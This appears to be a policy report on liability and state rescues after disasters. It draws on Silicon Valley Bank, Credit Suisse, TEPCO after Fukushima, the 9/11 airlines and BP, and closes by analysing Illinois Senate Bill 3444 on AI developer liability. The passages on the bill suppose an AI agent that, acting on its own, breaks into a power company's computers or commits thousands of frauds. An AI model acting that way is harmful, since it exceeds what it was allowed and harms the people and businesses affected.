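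More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The run was faster than the one on Continental Illinois, which had survived for more than a week after the rumours started.

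The FDIC first followed the normal procedure. On Friday, it announced that insured depositors would have access to their money by Monday. Uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week, plus a certificate entitling them to a share of whatever the FDIC recovered by selling the bank's assets. But on Sunday evening, the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury announced that every depositor would have access to all their money the next morning.

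To do this, the regulators used the systemic risk exception to the 1991 least-cost rule. The exception requires the same votes and consultation as putting a bank's parent company into orderly liquidation.

The authorities abandoned the Friday plan because they feared that customers of other banks would withdraw their deposits on Monday. Signature Bank in New York had lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours on Friday, and regulators closed it on Sunday and used the systemic risk exception there too. Many other regional banks also had large uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. The FDIC had failed to find an acceptable buyer for Silicon Valley Bank over the weekend, and thousands of companies with deposits there had payrolls to meet. Chari and Kehoe's argument about broken promises usually takes years to test, but here the authorities announced losses for large depositors and reversed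 the decision within about two days.

The protection did not cover shareholders or the bank's bondholders. The FDIC removed the senior managers, the parent company filed for bankruptcy the following week, and First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, later bought most of the business. But the Fed opened a lending programme for banks that had not failed. It lent against government bonds at their face value, even if they would have sold for much less. Banks with losses like Silicon Valley Bank's could therefore raise cash without selling their bonds, and their shareholders gave up nothing in return.

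When the FDIC uses the systemic risk exception, it must recover the resulting loss through a special assessment, an extra charge on the industry. In November 2023 it estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks at $16.3 billion. It decided to collect this over two years by charging each bank 0.134% a year of its uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would pay $134 million a year. The FDIC expected about 114 banking groups to pay.

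Basing the assessment on uninsured deposits was sensible, because banks with many of them had benefited most from the decision to protect such deposits at the failed banks. But the FDIC used deposits from the end of 2022, so no bank could reduce its charge by changing its behaviour. The assessment will encourage caution only if banks expect a similar one after the next failure.

Silicon Valley Bank tested only some of the reforms. It was the sixteenth-largest US bank, with $209 billion of assets, but it was not on the FSB's list of global systemically important banks, so it faced no capital surcharge and did not have to issue loss-absorbing bonds. A 2018 law had also loosened the rules for banks of its size. Regulators still treated its failure as a threat to the whole system, though they had spent a decade preparing for the failure of much bigger banks.

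Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that week that uninsured depositors at other banks would get the same treatment only if their bank's failure created a systemic risk. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma objected that this would encourage customers of small banks to move to large ones. The exchange closely resembled the one that followed the Comptroller's 1984 testimony about the eleven largest banks.

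### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse tested the reforms much more fully than Silicon Valley Bank did. It was on the FSB's list and had a surcharge, loss-absorbing bonds and a resolution plan that Swiss and foreign regulators had worked on for years.

Clients had lost trust in Credit Suisse after a series of scandals and losses, including more than $5 billion on the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021. They withdrew CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last three months of 2022, though the bank was still well capitalised on paper, with a capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of the year. The failures in the United States then made investors nervous about banks everywhere, and on 15 March 2023 the chairman of Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, ruled out investing more. The Swiss central bank made up to CHF 50 billion available, but the withdrawals continued.

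Under the resolution plan, the Swiss regulator FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, written off the riskiest bonds and turned more than CHF 50 billion of other bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would have opened on Monday as an independent bank with a great deal of capital. Instead, on Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse for about CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. The government used emergency powers to let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders.

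The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion more in loans, and the government guaranteed half. The government also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on a portfolio of Credit Suisse's assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.

As part of the deal, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds pay high interest because investors can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. In a normal failure, shareholders lose their whole stake before any bondholder loses money. Credit Suisse's AT1 holders got nothing, while its shareholders received about 40% of what their shares had been worth on Friday. European Union and British regulators quickly announced that in their countries shareholders would bear losses first.

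Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said a few days later that the resolution plan had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. No government had ever bailed in a bank of this size, and doing it during a panic could have frightened investors who held similar bonds from other banks. It was also unclear how quickly Credit Suisse could give new shares to American bondholders under US securities law.

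Clients had also lost trust in Credit Suisse before it ran short of capital. A bail-in would have added capital, but clients might have kept leaving a bank with the same name. They were more likely to stay if UBS took over. This is a good argument for the merger, but it also points to a weakness in the reforms, which handle losses better than they handle runs.

The merger was possible only because a healthy competitor, UBS, could take over Credit Suisse, as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. Switzerland would not have that option if UBS failed, because no other Swiss bank is nearly large enough to buy it. After the merger, UBS's assets were roughly twice the country's annual output.

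### How much investors lost

Defenders of the reforms can fairly reply that investors lost a great deal in both cases. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost almost everything, as Continental's had. Credit Suisse's shareholders had already lost most of their investment before the weekend, and the AT1 holders lost CHF 16 billion that governments might have protected in 2008.

Taxpayers also got their money back. UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without having used it, and Credit Suisse repaid the loans that the government had guaranteed. The Swiss government earned about CHF 200 million in fees. In the United States, the special assessment charged other banks for the cost of protecting large depositors. The FSB reviewed the episode in October 2023 and concluded that its framework was sound and that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative for the Swiss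 authorities. On this view, preparing the plan was useful even though the government did not use it, because it gave officials a fallback when they negotiated with UBS.

The Swiss government was repaid, but it had taken on a risk that no private investor would have accepted at that price, as the US Treasury had with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the outcome could have been much worse. Moral hazard also depends on who expects protection, regardless of what the state eventually pays. The uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank lost nothing, though some were sophisticated companies and the ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion in total. The holders of Credit Suisse's other loss-absorbing bonds also lost nothing and became creditors of a stronger bank, even though regulators had created those bonds to take losses in such a failure.

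The authorities therefore protected most lenders and imposed heavy losses on owners, roughly as happened at Continental Illinois. The main exception is the AT1 write-off, which gives lenders reason to doubt that the state will always protect them.

A bail-in would be harder to carry out after an AI disaster. Officials could estimate the sums at both banks within a weekend, but regulators cannot easily bail in a firm's creditors while courts are still deciding how much the firm owes its victims.

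### The written-off bonds in court

AT1 holders challenged the write-off, and in October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court cancelled FINMA's order. The court found that the bonds' terms did not permit the write-off, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and that the government's emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis either. It deferred a decision on whether investors would get their money back. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, reported that the ruling might leave UBS with billions in liabilities, or with none.

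FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described the case as still pending in late October 2026.

Other rulings have favored the government. *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reported in July that a New York appeals court had rejected a case brought by Credit Suisse bondholders. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and clarified when the state can be liable for it.

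In October the Supreme Court also ruled that the finance department had acted lawfully when it cancelled or cut bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The ruling overturned a decision by the lower court, which had also cancelled the write-off. This may encourage UBS and FINMA, but a manager's claim to a bonus raises different legal questions from an investor's claim under a bond contract.

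The outcome matters for bail-ins generally. Regulators would hesitate to write off bonds in a crisis if a court could reverse the decision years later, and investors who expected to win in court would have less reason to charge risky banks higher interest. A government that wants lenders to bear losses needs to write the power to impose those losses clearly into law, and into the bond contracts, before a crisis.

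### Stricter rules in Switzerland, looser ones in the United States

The main Swiss reform concerns the capital behind a bank's foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a Swiss parent bank owns a foreign subsidiary worth $50 billion and has funded 60% of it with capital and the rest with debt. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses $50 billion but has only $30 billion of capital behind it, so the other $20 billion comes out of the capital that supports its business at home. With 90% backing, the shortfall would be only $5 billion. A parent with that much backing could sell or close a troubled foreign business without endangering itself, which Credit Suisse had found difficult.

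The government wanted 100% backing, but on 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper house, voted 29 to 16 for 90%, according to APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A committee of the lower house, the National Council, backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12 on 24 November, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026). The committee's vote is a recommendation to the full chamber.

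UBS estimates that it would need about $16 billion more capital. Its options range from retaining profits to shrinking its international business (Foy, 2026, *'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?*). For Swiss taxpayers, a smaller UBS might be as useful as a better-capitalised one.

US regulators are moving in the other direction. In November 2025 they finished loosening the leverage rule, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total size regardless of risk. The requirement for the parent companies of the largest banks was 5%, and is now 3% plus half of their surcharge under the international method, for a total of 4.25% at JPMorgan Chase. Regulators argue that a strict leverage rule can encourage risk-taking, because a bank that needs as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan has a reason to prefer the loan.

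In March 2026 the Fed proposed lower surcharges, mainly by adjusting the second US score for recent economic growth. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this would cut the listed US banks' required capital by 3.8%. They point out that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis, adding over $1 trillion.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the banks, wants a bigger cut to account for all economic growth since 2012, which it puts at 91% before adjusting for inflation. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants requirements to rise instead.

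There is a reasonable case for some adjustment, because inflation alone does not make a bank more dangerous. But correcting the score does not determine how high the surcharges should be, and the expected-harm formula does not justify lowering them if they were already too low.

Not all of these changes are in force. In September the Fed voted 6 to 1 to finalise changes to its yearly stress tests, including averaging the results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). On 1 December its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote on the new capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). She also expects to finish the surcharge rules soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). For now, six US banks face higher surcharges at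 home than under the Basel method, and the gap is the largest on record (Walker, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, 2026).

One proposal responds more directly to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. It would require banks in the same size class to subtract from their capital any unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, with five years to adjust. It would not cover bonds that a bank says it will keep until maturity, which accounted for most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this change alone would raise capital requirements by 3.1% for banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion of assets, but that all the proposals together would lower them by 5.2%.

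## Tokyo Electric Power after Fukushima: unlimited liability and a state rescue

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is closer to what might follow an AI disaster than the banks and mortgage companies are. Its bill came mainly from harm to outsiders, while most of the money at risk in the banks and mortgage companies belonged to people who had chosen to lend it. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that about 470,000 people in and around Fukushima had to leave their homes.

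No law limited what TEPCO owed, and the government refused to introduce a limit. TEPCO survived anyway, and the state still supplies the money the company pays to victims.

### Unlimited liability and very little insurance

Under Japan's 1961 law on nuclear damage, a plant's operator must pay for all the harm an accident causes, whether or not it was careless. OECD NEA (2019), a report from the OECD's nuclear agency, describes Japan as one of the few countries with no limit on this liability. The United States has a cap, and Japanese power companies have asked for one too. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, they wanted the state to pay everything above a certain sum, but policymakers decided the public would not accept nuclear plants on those terms.

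Operators must also arrange cover in advance. World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* reports that the required amount doubled to ¥120 billion (about $800 million at 150 yen to the dollar) in January 2010, 14 months before the accident. Private insurers exclude damage from earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators buy that part of the cover from the government.

The law exempts an operator from liability if "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" causes the damage. If the government had applied this exemption, TEPCO would have owed nothing and the state would have had to help the victims itself. In May 2011 the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, ruled out both the exemption and a cap on TEPCO's liability. According to Insurance Journal (2011), this was because a disaster of that size had happened before, so the risk was known.

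But the same law required the government to help an operator whose damages exceeded its cover, if the government thought this necessary, and one of the law's stated aims was the healthy development of the nuclear industry. TEPCO's lenders therefore had firmer grounds for expecting help than lenders to large US banks did, although the law did not specify an amount.

### How the state supplied the money

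In August 2011 parliament created a public body to finance compensation. Its powers under the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011) include collecting contributions from nuclear operators and giving financial help under an approved business plan. The body, now known as the NDF, later took on the dismantling of the plant as well.

The state has given the NDF ¥15.4 trillion of special bonds, which the NDF can exchange for cash whenever it needs to. TEPCO estimates what it will owe, the NDF passes it the cash, and TEPCO pays the victims. TEPCO records this money as income instead of a loan, so a bill several times larger than its shareholders' funds did not make it insolvent. The payments continue almost every month, including one on 25 November (TEPCO, 2026).

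In October 2011 TEPCO expected to owe ¥1.01 trillion in compensation. By January 2026 its estimate had risen to ¥13.67 trillion, according to NDF and TEPCO's current business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026). Compulsory cover supplied about ¥191 billion of that, or 1.4%. Nobody could have worked out in 2011 how large a loss TEPCO's creditors needed to absorb.

TEPCO also needed capital, because it had to buy fuel to replace the output of its idle reactors while clean-up costs rose. In July 2012 the NDF paid ¥1 trillion for new shares, which give it just over half the votes and which it could convert to get more than two-thirds.

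The latest official total is about ¥23.4 trillion, made up of ¥15.4 trillion for compensation and decontamination and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant. The dismantling figure could easily prove too low. Just preparing for large-scale removal of the melted fuel will take 12 to 15 years. In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit, which checks public spending, warned that the work may cost much more than planned (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*).

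### Who is paying it back

The board's findings also appear in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). By March 2026 the state had supplied ¥11.5 trillion for compensation and recovered ¥3.58 trillion of it.

Most repayments come from two levies. All nuclear operators contribute to a general levy, which totals ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of this, and companies uninvolved in the accident pay the rest, almost two-thirds. TEPCO alone pays a special levy, which varies with what it can afford. It paid nothing for the 2022 fiscal year, when high fuel prices caused a loss, then ¥230 billion for 2023, ¥70 billion for 2024 and ¥40 billion for 2025.

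The state also hopes to make ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares, which would require an average price of ¥1,500. The average in the 2025 fiscal year was ¥615, at which the gain would be only about ¥1 trillion. The board calculated how long it would take to recover the full ¥15.4 trillion on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Special levy per year | Gain on shares | Recovery complete | TEPCO's total levies |
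|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets met | ¥50bn, later ¥100bn | ¥4tn | 2050 | ¥5.1tn |
| Only the levy target met | ¥50bn, later ¥100bn | ¥1tn | 2059 | ¥6.6tn |
| Only the share target met | ¥40bn | ¥4tn | 2054 | ¥4.5tn |
| Neither target met | ¥40bn | ¥1tn | 2065 | ¥5.6tn |

Even if everything goes to plan, the levies TEPCO pays would cover only a third of the ¥15.4 trillion. The gain on the state's shares would cover another ¥4 trillion, and the remaining ¥6.3 trillion would come mainly from other operators and from state money for storing contaminated soil. As with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, counting the share gain as repayment ignores the risk the state took.

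These calculations leave out interest. The government borrows from banks to finance the scheme, and taxpayers pay the interest. It came to only ¥51 billion over 15 years while Japanese rates were near zero. At the rate the government was paying in March 2026, just under 1.3%, it would be about ¥102 billion a year, nearly as much as TEPCO's two levies for 2025 (¥107.5 billion).

The arrangement also gives the state a financial interest in letting TEPCO, which caused a nuclear accident, restart its other reactors. According to the plan's estimate, running one more reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant improves TEPCO's yearly result by about ¥100 billion. A separate safety regulator decides on restarts, which reduces the conflict of interest, but any government that hopes to recover the cost of a rescue from a firm's profits will face a similar one.

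According to the plan, there is no visible path to the ¥4 trillion. TEPCO has spent more cash than it earned every year since 2018, and it now wants outside investors. In December 2026 it was considering letting them buy a majority of its non-nuclear business, with the state keeping a veto over key decisions, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). A careless split could leave the accident's costs with a company that had few assets. The plan therefore requires any deal to keep money flowing from the profitable businesses to Fukushima.

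### What happened to victims, lenders, shareholders and executives

By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥7.9 trillion to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.7 trillion for decontamination and soil storage. A government panel widened compensation for mental suffering only in December 2022, after courts had awarded more than its guidelines allowed. About 1.37 million people have since received an average of roughly ¥254,000.

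Many victims consider the payments inadequate. In September 2026 an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million in total to some of the 221 evacuees who had sought ¥2.9 billion. Another 176 evacuees had settled in August, and their lawyers called the sum "not sufficient", according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Those evacuees dropped their claims against the government because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that more than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026.

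State help can also reduce a firm's payments in less visible ways. From May 2025 TEPCO subtracted ¥433 million from compensation for seafood businesses because they had received government grants to find new customers. The economy ministry said the grants were not meant to cover losses, and TEPCO eventually accepted that it should not have made the deductions.

TEPCO had about ¥5 trillion of bonds in issue, and its bondholders lost nothing. Japanese law gave holders of power companies' bonds a claim ahead of most other creditors, including accident victims, so in a bankruptcy bondholders would have been paid before evacuees. This was a valid argument for keeping the company out of bankruptcy, although the government could also have let it fail and paid the victims directly.

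Banks lent TEPCO nearly ¥2 trillion in the weeks after the accident. Edano suggested that they forgive some of their older loans, but they did not. However, they have had to leave their money in the company, and the current plan calls for them to keep renewing their loans.

The shareholders suffered much more. TEPCO's shares traded at about ¥2,100 just before the tsunami, and the company has paid no dividend since. But the government did not cancel the shares, as it could have in a bankruptcy, so the old owners kept a stake that still has value.

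TEPCO's president and chairman lost their jobs, but no former executive has had to pay for the accident. In July 2022, after 48 shareholders sued on the company's behalf, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.32 trillion, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The four could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of this, so they were almost entirely judgment-proof.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025), although a government assessment in 2002 had pointed to the danger. The court did not consider such long-term predictions urgent enough to require immediate action, and the shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives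 over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). Three months before the High Court's ruling, the Supreme Court had upheld the criminal acquittal of two of the four executives (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*).

The government had refused TEPCO an exemption from liability because the risk was known, while the High Court cleared TEPCO's managers because the tsunami was not foreseeable. The two decisions answered different legal questions, but together they left the company with all of the liability.

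### Was this a de facto cap?

Before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had about 1.6 billion shares, worth roughly ¥3.4 trillion. At the average price in the 2025 fiscal year, those shares were worth about ¥1 trillion. The old shareholders have therefore lost about ¥2.4 trillion, a tenth of the estimated cost of the accident. This somewhat understates their loss, because most other Japanese shares rose strongly over the same period. The levies TEPCO still has to pay are not an additional loss, because investors already allow for them in the share price.

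Most of this cap comes from limited liability. Shareholders could not have lost more than ¥3.4 trillion, even though the law set no limit on TEPCO's liability for damages. The rescue saved them about ¥1 trillion of that. It also protected the banks, which would otherwise have had to share TEPCO's remaining assets with the victims.

The victims received much more than they would have in a bankruptcy without state help, and more than they would have under a liability cap. TEPCO had less than ¥3 trillion of shareholders' funds before the accident. Even combined with everything its banks had lent, that would have fallen far short of the ¥11.7 trillion the company has paid out so far.

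A rescue can thus compensate victims in full while doing little to deter firms from causing harm. The hypothetical AI developer at the start of this report shows how far the two can separate. It had $300 billion to lose, faced a small chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and would buy its safety precaution only if it had more than $240 billion at stake. Suppose its interest rate is 3%:

| What happens after the disaster | Victims receive | Firm's loss in today's money | Buys the precaution? |
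|---|---|---|---|
| No state help | $300bn | $300bn | Yes |
| State pays victims and takes all the firm has | $1tn | $300bn | Yes |
| State pays victims and the firm repays $10bn a year for 30 years | $1tn | $196bn | No |
| State pays victims and asks for nothing back | $1tn | $0 | No |

The third arrangement resembles TEPCO's. The firm eventually pays $300 billion, but because it pays no interest, the delay cuts the real cost by about a third, which is enough to change its decision. Charging interest would restore the real cost to the full $300 billion without taking anything from the victims, if the firm could afford it.

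The figures do not show that an expected rescue caused the accident. The lawsuits were about whether TEPCO's managers should have believed the tsunami forecasts, and a manager who dismisses a danger won't spend much to prevent it, whatever the liability rule. Unlimited liability evidently did not make TEPCO's managers cautious enough, but the same could have happened at a company that expected no rescue.

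The general levy adds little deterrence either, because other operators pay it whether or not their plants are safe. If they had agreed before the accident to share such losses, they would have had a reason to inspect one another's plants. Trout recommends an insurer owned by AI developers, and one attraction of this arrangement is that it would give them a similar reason to inspect one another.

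### American airlines after 11 September 2001

Congress took the opposite approach to liability after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within 11 days it passed a law that limited liability to existing insurance coverage, around $1.5 billion per plane, for the airlines whose planes were hijacked. The law also gave the industry $5 billion in grants and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

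Congress also created a taxpayer-funded program to compensate the injured and the families of the dead. Families who applied had to give up most rights to sue, and about 97% of the families of those killed applied. The fund paid around $7 billion, and claimants did not have to prove that an airline had been careless. As in Japan, victims received public money that they might not have been able to collect from the companies, but the airlines did not have to repay any of it.

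The airlines had a better claim to sympathy than TEPCO, because the hijackers had meant to kill people and the airlines had lost passengers and crew. But in 2001 the airlines were also responsible for screening passengers, and they usually hired contractors to do it. The limit on their liability meant that a court could not bankrupt them even if it found the screening negligent.

Congress set this limit after the attacks, so it could have made the airlines less careful beforehand only if they had expected it. The law also let the government limit an airline's liability to third parties to $100 million for attacks in the following 180 days, and take responsibility for the rest. Insurers had just given notice that they would cut their cover for terrorism damage on the ground to $50 million, and without more cover many planes could not have flown.

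A government board approved only about $1.6 billion of the $10 billion in loan guarantees, and it took rights to buy shares in some of the borrowers. It turned down United Airlines, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and kept flying through three years of bankruptcy. US Airways, which had gone bankrupt earlier that year, also kept flying. Governments therefore do not always have to save a company's investors to keep its service running.

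### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A 1990 law capped the responsible company's liability for economic damage at $75 million but did not limit what it had to pay for the clean-up. BP, which owned most of the well, said it would not rely on the cap. In June, under pressure from the White House, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims.

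BP's total bill eventually exceeded $65 billion before tax. Much of this went on cleanup, fines and penalties, which the liability cap did not cover, so the total cannot be compared directly with the cap. But the claims fund alone was over 250 times the cap.

BP probably waived the cap partly out of self-interest. The cap does not apply if a company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and in 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent. BP also depended on the US government for drilling rights and contracts, and relying on the cap might have put them at risk while saving little money.

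The deterrent was much stronger at BP than at TEPCO. BP suspended its dividend, replaced its chief executive and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets. Its shareholders paid for most of the damage, but taxpayers paid for some, because BP could deduct much of its spending from taxable profits. Its first big charge, $32 billion in 2010, reduced its tax by about $10 billion.

BP could pay because it had about $100 billion of shareholders' funds and had earned almost $17 billion the year before. The case therefore doesn't show what a government would have done if BP had run out of money. Many British pension funds held BP shares, so Britain might have found it hard not to intervene.

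### Why the outcomes differed

The clearest difference between BP and TEPCO is that only BP could pay what it owed. The public blamed both companies, and both owed far more than their insurance or a statutory cap would have covered. Because TEPCO could not pay, the Japanese government had to choose between rescuing the company and finding another way to pay the victims, a choice no government faced with BP.

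The need for continued service mattered too. TEPCO supplied electricity to the Tokyo region and had to keep the damaged reactors cool, and nobody was ready to take over either job. Grounding the airlines would have harmed the whole American economy. By contrast, other companies could have taken over BP's wells and sold the same oil. But as United's bankruptcy shows, a government can keep a service going and still impose losses on the company's owners and lenders.

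Blame seems to have affected the form of help more than whether help came. Congress could openly limit the airlines' liability because most people blamed the terrorists. The Japanese government could not limit TEPCO's liability without appearing to excuse the company, so it kept the liability unlimited and supplied the money to pay the claims. This is only a plausible reading, since it rests on three cases from two countries.

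A frontier AI firm could end up in any of these positions. If it had $200 billion of assets and its model caused $20 billion of damage, it could pay, as BP did. It could not pay for $1 trillion of damage, and the government's response might then depend on who else was to blame. If the model had helped terrorists build a weapon, the firm could present itself as another victim of their crime, as the airlines did, even if its safeguards had been poor. That argument would be much harder to make if the model had caused the harm on its own, but the government might still rescue the firm if customers depended on its service.

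## Illinois Senate Bill 3444: a written limit on AI liability

TEPCO had no limit on its liability, and BP had one but chose not to use it. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced a bill that would limit AI developers' liability before any disaster had happened. Senate Bill 3444 would free a developer from paying anything for certain catastrophes if it had met some conditions, rather than cap the payment at a dollar amount. The bill has stalled, and Illinois has enacted a different AI law that leaves liability unchanged.

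### Which developers and disasters it covers

Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), applies to any developer that has trained or started to train a "frontier model". A model counts if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. Wired reported that the bill would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

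The protection covers only "critical harm", which depends on both the size of the harm and its cause. At least 100 people must have died or suffered serious injury, or the damage to property must come to at least $1 billion. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

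A developer could claim protection if terrorists used its model to help make a biological weapon that killed 200 people. It could also claim protection if an AI agent, acting on its own, broke into a power company's computers and caused $3 billion of damage. But if human hackers had directed the agent throughout the same attack, ordinary liability law would apply, however great the damage.

The bill does not explicitly require the 100 victims or the $1 billion to come from a single incident. If a court added separate incidents together, a model that committed thousands of small frauds on its own could eventually pass $1 billion, and its developer might then owe nothing to the people the model had defrauded.

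### What a developer must do to qualify

SB 3444 would protect a developer only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company is generally reckless only if it consciously ignores a serious risk, so the bill would protect a developer that had merely been negligent. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who called this a very low bar. Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

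The developer must also have published two documents. One is a safety protocol that summarises how it tests for critical harms, what level of risk would make it act, how it protects the model from theft and how it would monitor the model after release. The other is a transparency report that summarises the test results. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this. For instance, a developer must say whether it uses outside testers but does not have to use any. It can also black out trade secrets.

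The bill protects a developer only if it followed its own protocol before releasing the model, but protection does not depend on following the protocol afterwards. A developer that promised to monitor its model and then failed to would lose its immunity only if the failure was reckless.

A developer can skip the publication requirement for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated. A developer that has a similar protocol can instead qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with a similar law in another state would also count. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

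A developer that ignored all these conditions would break no rule, but it could not claim immunity. The bill outright prohibits only false statements made when a developer certifies that it has an agreement with a federal agency, and it sets no penalty for them.

### How liability could fall to zero

A developer that qualifies "shall not be held liable for critical harms". The text does not limit this protection to the part of the loss above $1 billion, so once the harm is large enough, the developer owes nothing for any of it.

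Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and damages property without injuring anyone. The developer was negligent but not reckless, has published its documents and has enough money to pay for the damage.

| Damage | Developer owes under ordinary negligence law | Under a $1bn cap | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
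| $1.1bn | $1.1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $50bn | $50bn | $1bn | $0 |

The same thing happens with deaths. If courts awarded $5 million for each one, a developer would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

The bill could even penalise a safety measure. If a $1.1 billion accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, an automatic shut-off that limited the damage to $0.9 billion would save society an expected $2 million a year. But it would raise the developer's expected liability from zero to $9 million a year.

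Few developers could predict damage precisely enough to exploit this. Managers who deliberately let the damage grow past the threshold would also be acting intentionally or recklessly, so the company would lose its immunity. The larger problem is that a merely negligent developer would owe no damages for a disaster far above $1 billion, so it would not save any damages by making one less likely. Even a $20 billion cap on damages would preserve some financial incentive to reduce that risk.

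The threshold would also reverse the usual arguments in a lawsuit. Victims would try to prove that the total damage was below $1 billion, while the developer would argue that it had done more harm than they claimed. A court might have to add up everyone's losses before deciding whether anyone was entitled to compensation.

Victims could still sue a company that had deployed the agent carelessly, because the bill protects only the developer, but that company might have far less money. Some might also be able to sue under another state's law. Limiting the immunity to losses above $1 billion would have turned it into an ordinary cap and removed the sudden drop in liability.

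### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favour, arguing that state laws should avoid inconsistent rules and lead towards a national standard. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

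Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". He said developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for very little, and that they need the threat of liability to make them worry about such events.

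Senator Cunningham soon told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI disowned the provision in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a common approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the immunity for an endorsement.

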